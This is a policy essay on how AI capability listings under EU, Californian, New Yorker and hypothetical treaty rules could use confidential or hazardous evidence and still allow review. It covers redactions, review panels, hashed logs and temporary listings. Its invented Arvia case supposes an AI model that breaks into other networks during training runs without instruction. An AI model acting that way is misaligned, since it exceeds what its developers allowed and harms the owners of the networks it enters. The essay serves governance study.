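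Article 78 also requires authorities to protect the data they obtain with adequate cybersecurity and to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but it could make a decision harder to reopen, as in the Stockholm reviews. The Commission could argue that it needs the evidence for as long as a model stays on the list.

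The Commission can demand as much access to a model's source code and weights (its parameters) as the company's own employees have, so it doesn't have to depend on the company's account of the model. It can also make the company switch off logging of the Commission's tests. The company then can't see the test questions, which matters if they contain hazardous information or if the Commission wants to reuse them.

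The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, after considering their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert it thinks isn't independent. Such an evaluation would provide much of the independent reading that a secret test annex needs, but the Commission both chooses the experts and makes the decision.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

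The AI Act also created a scientific panel, which can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. An alert can lead the European Commission to designate the model. The Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to the panel, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

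The rules for alerts are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). An alert needs the support of a simple majority, which is 31 members on a full panel. If members need confidential data from a developer first, the request goes through several steps:

1. The member leading the task, called the rapporteur, gets the backing of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members.
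2. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the data and why the request asks for no more than necessary.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is justified, taking trade secrets into account.
4. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the data from the developer.
5. The rapporteur declares what the data are for and how the panel will protect them. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

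Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the result, and only for a limited time. On a full panel, the other 57 of the 60 people voting on an alert may therefore have to rely on what those three tell them. The three may not be able to say much, because every member has signed a confidentiality declaration and the regulation doesn't say how much they may share with the rest. On the Stockholm committee, by contrast, every member can choose to read the confidential papers.

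Limiting access to three readers makes leaks less likely, and a small group can study difficult data more closely than 60 people could. But a developer resisting an alert could reasonably ask what the other 57 members based their votes on. The panel could reduce this problem by having the three readers write a summary for the other members and record any disagreement among themselves.

The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks. If it decides not to investigate or take other measures, it closes the alert. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last ground is so broad that an official might use it to hide an opinion that embarrassed a European developer, although nothing suggests that anyone has done so.

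### Redactions in California and New York

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that AI developers structure their operations to exploit differences between jurisdictions. The EU's law limits this by covering any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Many leading developers are also subject to California law, which regulates what companies may redact but has no list of dangerous models.

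California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a report with each new model of this kind. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

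A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of its redactions in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A company can label an information hazard as a "public safety" redaction, a category the OPCW's tiers lack. The company must also justify its redactions, which makes it harder to withhold a trade secret by claiming it is dangerous. But the redaction rule doesn't require the company to show anyone the full text, so a wrong label, like the one METR found in an Anthropic report, may go unnoticed.

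California requires large AI developers to summarize the risks from models they use internally and send the summaries to its emergency services office. The state's public records law doesn't apply to those summaries, so officials learn more than the public does.

A five-year retention period is long enough for most disputes over a commercial product, but it may be too short for a treaty listing, which can last for decades. The law doesn't require a company to keep evidence for as long as someone relies on conclusions drawn from it.

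The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have let the state's attorney general and homeland security division read a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The company would have had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original version is still a useful model for a treaty because it would have given officials a right to the full text without making it public.

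The EU and California rules differ most in who can read the withheld material:

| Rule | Accepted reasons for withholding | Must the company justify them? | Who can read the full material |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of models | Intellectual property, confidential business information, trade secrets | Article 52 doesn't specify | The Commission |
| EU proceedings for a fine | Business secrets and other confidential information | Yes, for each document, if the Commission asks | The Commission, and normally the developer's approved outside advisers |
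| EU scientific panel's requests for data | Trade secrets, confidential business information, data security | Not specified; the panel has to justify its request | The AI Office, the rapporteur and two contributors |
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | The company, unless an authority obtains the material |

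### Two findings by the companies themselves

AI companies make the most important capability findings themselves. Two cases from 2026 show how differently secrecy can affect these findings. Anthropic published a report called a system card with Claude Opus 5.5, which gave its conclusions on whether the model had reached the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework.

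In each case the public has a conclusion and can compare it with a published definition. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model was Critical if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A reader can understand that standard but would need much more information to check whether a model meets it. The most convincing proof would be a set of working attacks, which OpenAI couldn't safely publish before the systems' owners had fixed the flaws.

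Much of the danger in revealing an attack passes once the flaw it exploits is repaired. A company could therefore commit to its evidence by publishing hashes, as Anthropic does for software flaws, and reveal each attack after the repair. Outsiders could then check a Critical finding at least partly, though perhaps a year late.

Biological findings are harder to disclose later than software vulnerabilities, because no update makes a model's correct plan for making a pathogen safe to publish. The company can publish scores, the number of tests and the graders' qualifications, but not the model's best answers, even though the conclusion may depend on them.

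Readers also have to consider what the company gains from its conclusion. A finding that a model is below a threshold usually lets the company release it with fewer restrictions, so the finding deserves more outside checking. A finding that a model is dangerous is easier to believe because it looks like an admission, but readers can trust it too much. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, suggested that companies' warnings about their own AI could be partly marketing, according to cash.ch. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

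SB 53 gives readers limited information about who else saw the evidence. It requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A reader can learn from this that someone else tested the model, but not necessarily whether the tester saw the company's own results or could have published a disagreement with them.

### What government institutes publish

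Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models before and after release, but depends on companies for pre-release access. In May 2024 it published results for several leading models but identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell whose models they were. A listing body could use such results to decide that a type of capability needed controls, but not to list a particular model.

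The institute has also published results for named models. In November and December 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports gave scores and described the tests in general terms.

People can request unpublished results from the British government under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or national security. Before refusing, it would usually have to weigh the public interest, so a requester could argue that the public interest favours disclosure. But a company that had shared its model voluntarily might share less next time if the results were released against its wishes.

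The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. It too relies on voluntary agreements with American developers. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because anyone could download the models, the centre didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to test them and didn't risk losing access by criticising them.

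A treaty body that relied on national institutes would have to watch for uneven disclosure. Published evidence could accumulate against foreign models that anyone can download, while governments kept the results for their own leading companies unpublished. The IAEA had a similar problem when it received more intelligence about Iran than about Pakistan.

### Can an international body receive the secret part?

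The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report that summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. It gives the panel no power to demand a company's data and no system for classifying and storing secret files. A government or company could still brief panel members privately, but it would have no treaty rule to rely on if they leaked the information, and the panel would struggle to cite evidence its readers couldn't see.

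In their direct dialogue, the United States and China can show each other anything they choose, including classified test results, but neither has to share what it learns with anyone else. A company named in those talks would have no file to request, and other countries couldn't use the evidence to support a listing.

Under a narrower EU rule, *Article 78*, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it adequately. The provision refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries", which doesn't obviously include a UN panel or a treaty secretariat. A new treaty would probably have to create its own legal basis for receiving the Commission's files.

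Uuk reported in November 2026 that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. If governments negotiate one, the European Commission may already hold some of the best evidence about particular models, but the rules under which it obtained that evidence would make it difficult to show to the other parties.

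## How could an AI listing use withheld evidence and stay open to challenge?

No treaty yet has a schedule of AI capabilities to which a government could propose additions. The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the convention's rules on risk cover AI systems in general but don't address the capabilities of general-purpose models. A listing procedure would have to come from a new agreement, and a detailed draft of one already exists.

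### What the proposals cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 15-article agreement, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The agreement aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The drafters would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Counting operations also avoids many arguments over secret evidence, because inspectors don't have to judge how dangerous a model is.

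The draft's research restrictions do require that judgement. They cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. A Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" (allowed under monitoring) or "prohibited". This is effectively a listing, and the evidence for it would often be hazardous, because a convincing account of why a training method is dangerous may also explain how to use it.

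Every party would send a representative to the division, but the United States and China, the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, could each veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Researchers could ask the division to clarify or move a boundary. But none of the draft's 15 articles sets a standard of proof for restricting a method, requires the division to give reasons, or lets a developer appeal. Only governments could use the disputes procedure, in which the council may order closed technical sessions. A researcher who thought the division had misjudged a method might also struggle to find support, because the ban on sharing prohibited research covers publishing and teaching it. The draft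 leaves many details to annexes, which could fill some of these gaps.

Scher and colleagues did more to protect secrets. Before a monitored training run, the technical body's staff could examine all the code and data under supervision, with a log of who had read what. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices away. But the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered, so a Korean developer's secrets could reach two governments whose companies compete with it.

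The draft is vaguest about evidence where the consequences are most severe. A party with "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage or even bomb the facilities as a last resort. It would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but not the evidence.

Most other proposals are about checking whether parties comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that inspection methods have historically had to avoid leaking military secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest data centres and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits overseen by a network of AI safety institutes. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin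 and Kelly (2026) argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development.

These methods would help show that someone had broken a rule, but a listing body first has to decide what the rule should cover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats which capabilities are too dangerous to spread as a question that still needs research.

Governments have begun to ask for something closer to a listing. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called in September 2026 for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. Someone would have to show that the system had crossed the threshold, and the best evidence would probably be a company's own records.

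### An invented case

In this invented case, a treaty has a schedule of AI capabilities, a review committee of 30 experts, and a conference of all parties that votes on listings. The treaty body also chooses, vets and pays a panel of independent reviewers. A country called Arvia proposes to list AI systems that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, as shown by at least 200 successes in 1,000 trials of a reference test. Developers would need a licence to release a listed system.

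Arvia has three pieces of evidence:

- Internal logs from Tessel, an Arvian AI company, show that its newest model broke into other networks during 12 training runs, although nobody had told it to. Arvia's regulator forced Tessel to disclose them.
- Arvia's AI institute tested the model on a copy of a water utility's control network, and it succeeded in 290 of 1,000 trials. The transcripts contain working attacks on equipment that utilities will need years to replace.
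- An intelligence report claims that a military laboratory in another country, Borea, has a system with the same ability.

Each item is secret from someone with a reason to dispute it. Tessel's competitors haven't seen the logs, Tessel hasn't seen the test transcripts, and Borea hasn't seen the intelligence report. The committee therefore handles the three items differently:

| Step | Tessel's logs | Test result | Intelligence report |
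|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Every party receives a hash of each log; the logs stay at Tessel | The committee receives the score and the test rules; the transcripts stay at the institute | Arvia shows the whole report to three reviewers |
| Grading | Commercial secret, for three years | Information hazard, with no expiry date | State secret, reconsidered every year |
| Expert review | Reviewers open a random sample | An independent team repeats the test | Reviewers question Arvia about its sources |
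| Summary | Number and dates of the break-ins | Scores, test conditions and any failed repeats | The core allegation |
| Reply | Competitors' outside experts read the sampled logs | A cleared specialist acts for Tessel | Borea answers or offers an inspection |
| Decision | Supports the test result | Main ground for the listing | Corroboration only |
| Later review | Tessel keeps the logs while the listing lasts | New test every six months | Arvia confirms or withdraws the report |

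Tessel has to commit to hashes of its logs before the reviewers choose a sample, so that it can't edit the logs they ask for. The hashes don't prove that the logs were accurate when Tessel's computers wrote them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers, which could give reviewers a separate record to compare with the logs. The device is only a schematic design so far.

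The reviewers should sample the training runs in which Tessel reports no break-in, because Tessel has already admitted to break-ins in the others. Suppose there were 400 runs, Tessel reports no break-in in 388 of them, and the reviewers open 60 of those 388. If Tessel has hidden break-ins in 20 of the 388, the reviewers have a 97% chance of opening at least one of those 20. If it has hidden them in only five, the chance is 57%.

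The confidentiality grade expires after three years unless Tessel can justify an extension, because commercial secrets usually become less sensitive over time. Competitors' outside experts read the logs under a protective order, as in American trade cases, because a competitor bound by the listing may notice an innocent explanation that the reviewers missed. Unlike the Stockholm code, the treaty requires Tessel to keep the logs for as long as the listing lasts, in case someone asks to reopen the listing.

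The test transcripts never leave Arvia's institute, because every copy could leak and most committee members can judge the result without reading the attacks. The hazard grade also prevents Arvia from releasing them on its own authority, since many of the utilities at risk are in other countries. A reviewer checks that each withheld passage is dangerous and not merely embarrassing to the institute.

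An independent team could repeat the test in a secure computing environment, which would hide the tasks from Tessel and the model from the team. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes such a system. Its developers used it to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private safety benchmark and, with Singapore's AI safety institute, on prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Those tests are much simpler than a break-in that takes a model hundreds of steps, so the system may not be ready for this job.

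If it isn't, the independent team can work at Arvia's institute, on computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technical methods that don't yet work. After a first score of 290 successes, chance alone would usually put the second between about 250 and 330, so a score of 150 would suggest that the two tests differed in some important way.

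Tessel's specialist reads the transcripts but, as in the solvent example, a well-aimed question to Tessel would give away the secret. One way to avoid this is to send every developer the same questionnaire. If only two of its 60 questions matter, Tessel can answer them without learning which two. Tessel can also run its own tasks under the public test rules and publish the result, which would help if it believed a quirk in the institute's tasks had inflated the score.

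Arvia has to show the reviewers its whole intelligence report, including its analysts' doubts, because it could otherwise select the passages that help its case. If Arvia refuses, the committee ignores the report, much as EU judges do when an authority won't let them see its evidence. Borea learns the core allegation, that one of its military laboratories has had such a system since the spring. It can deny this, or invite inspectors in and negotiate what they see.

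The listing doesn't need the report, so the report counts only as corroboration. The entry names a capability without accusing any country, so the committee has to decide whether the capability exists and is dangerous. The report helps show that the capability has spread beyond one company, which strengthens the case for international action.

The committee's published reasons must be enough to justify the listing without the intelligence report. The committee could state that the model passed the threshold in two tests, that an independent team ran the second, and that the logs show the same ability outside a test. The reviewers publish their own opinion alongside these reasons. Arvia and Tessel can ask for redactions to that opinion but can't veto it.

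After the conference votes for the listing, any government or developer bound by it can appeal to members of the panel who didn't work on the case. They read the full evidence and can send the decision back if the evidence doesn't support the published reasons. This gives developers the independent review that the Stockholm Convention lacks, although the conference could vote the same way again.

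### Objections to the design

Developers hold the best evidence about their models and could keep it from the committee. In the invented case, the committee has Tessel's logs only because Arvia's regulator demanded them. The treaty could let the committee assume that missing evidence would have supported the listing, so that a developer would lose by hiding it. Scher and colleagues included two other useful rules. Their technical body could refuse to allow a training run if it didn't get enough access to the data, and nondisclosure agreements couldn't stop employees from reporting violations. Developers could also be required to register tests before running them, as the EU now requires for pesticide studies.

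These rules should be enough for models that companies sell, because outsiders can test those models. They are much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, because the committee may not know that evidence is missing. Companies may also fight the rules before a treaty exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

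A government could also claim that information was hazardous in order to protect its own companies or burden foreign ones. Even when the danger is real, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the government is acting for security or national advantage. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the US government used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. People also disagree about how large some of the hazards are. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* accepts that AI might help unskilled people develop weapons of mass destruction, but considers it uncertain whether that risk is real or hypothetical.

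The best protection against a government using the list to burden its companies' foreign rivals is to require it to test its own companies' most capable models first, on tasks that the reviewers choose. This requirement should deter most proposals aimed only at foreign companies, although a government could still propose listing a capability that its own companies had no interest in selling. Arvia's proposal is fairly credible because its own company would be the first to need a licence.

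It is harder to stop a government from shielding its companies. The hazard grade limits the number of copies but never keeps evidence from the reviewers, so Arvia couldn't use it to hide Tessel's logs. But Arvia could have made no proposal and kept the test result to itself. Other governments could then test any model Tessel released, but they would know nothing about its unreleased models.

The cleared reviewers might come from only a few countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Many qualified reviewers will therefore have worked for an American or Chinese company, and countries without such companies may doubt their independence. The Tribune already objects that the United States and China have "built a private room for themselves" by setting up a bilateral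 dialogue on AI.

The treaty body could do its own vetting, so that reviewers wouldn't need an American or Chinese security clearance. It could fill the panel by region, as the OPCW does for its Confidentiality Commission, and assign every case at least one reviewer from a country without a leading AI company. These rules would broaden the panel's membership quickly, but building expertise would take years. Arvia could still refuse to show its intelligence report to a reviewer from an unfriendly country, in which case the report wouldn't count. These measures would therefore answer the objection only partly at first, and the treaty body would have to pay for training to answer it more fully.

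A leak of model data can't be undone. Once a model's weights are online, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. A review body that collected weights from several companies would be an obvious target for spies, but the committee never needs them. In the invented case, Tessel's model stays on protected computers, the reviewers take away only scores and notes, and the secretariat holds only hashes and summaries.

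That is a good enough answer for the weights, because the review adds few new places to steal them from. It works less well for ideas, since a reviewer who learns how Tessel trained its model can't forget it. Barring reviewers from working for competitors for a few years would help, and so would showing each reviewer only the logs in the sample. The unfiltered sharing in the draft by Scher and colleagues would undo much of this protection by sending whatever the technical body learned to two more governments.

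Finally, AI may change faster than a committee can review it. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* compares AI with UN talks on cyber conflict, in which governments first convened a group of experts in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The Novichok listing was much quicker, but still took about 20 months from the first proposal to entry into force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year. Over 20 months it would fall by a factor of

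3^(20/12) ≈ 6.2.

If a model with the dangerous ability took 10²⁴ operations to train when a government proposed the listing, an equally capable one would take only about 1.6 × 10²³ when the listing took effect. An entry based on training computation would not cover the later model, but Arvia's would, because it depends on the test score. The six-monthly tests would also show when the tasks had become too easy, or when utilities had replaced the vulnerable equipment.

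A performance entry with regular tests deals well with changes after a listing, but it does not speed up the first decision, which could still take a year or more while developers released systems with the ability under review. A temporary listing could cover that gap, and it is also one option for evidence that nobody can safely describe.

### Evidence that nobody can summarise safely

Arvia could at least publish its test scores. If its institute had instead discovered a cheap way to give the same ability to models that anyone can download, even a one-sentence summary would reveal too much, as with the solvent. The treaty could exclude such evidence, admit it only as corroboration, or allow a temporary listing that lapses unless the parties renew it.

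A hypothetical example illustrates each rule's drawbacks. Suppose that over several years governments submit ten findings of this kind, six correct and four wrong. The committee has separate, publishable evidence strong enough to support a listing for three of the correct findings and for one of the wrong ones, where the evidence is misleading. Suppose also that an independent team repeats the work within six months, confirms all six correct findings, and catches three of the four errors.

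| Rule | Correct findings listed | Wrong findings listed at first | Wrong findings still listed after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude, even if other evidence exists | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Corroboration only | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Temporary listing | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The first row applies if the committee drops the whole proposal. If it excluded only the secret finding and considered the rest, it would list the same four items as under the corroboration rule. The secret finding would matter only when the public evidence wasn't quite enough.

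The temporary rule gives the best result here only because somebody repeats the work. If nobody does, the parties have no new reason to keep or drop a listing after six months, and all four wrong findings could stay on the schedule through routine renewals. The emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues has this weakness, because a change to the research boundaries needs the council's approval after 30 days, but the council doesn't have to obtain new evidence first. Thirty days is also very little time to repeat a difficult experiment.

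A temporary listing also carries a risk that these numbers leave out. People will infer from an unexplained emergency entry that governments have found something. That might do little harm if the listing was wrong, since there would be nothing to find. But if a correct listing lapsed because the vote fell short, people would still know there was something to look for, and it would no longer be controlled.

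The right rule depends mainly on who could release the evidence. A government can declassify its own intelligence, so allowing undisclosed reports only to corroborate other evidence gives it a reason to disclose more. That rule makes less sense for a hazardous finding that nobody can safely release, because refusing to act on the finding puts people at risk without making any government more open. A temporary listing fits that case better. A listing body should exclude evidence that a proposer won't show even to the independent reviewers, whatever reason the proposer gives for secrecy.

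The treaty would need strict conditions to stop temporary listings from becoming permanent by default. An initial listing could last six months and require the reviewers to agree that no safe summary was possible. Renewal could require a larger majority of the parties and a report from a new team that had reproduced the finding. Each later renewal would need another new team. If the finding were real, the committee would have to keep recruiting qualified people to study it, and each new team would increase the number of people who knew the secret. The treaty could limit that risk by keeping teams to two or three people and requiring renewal less often after two teams had confirmed the finding.
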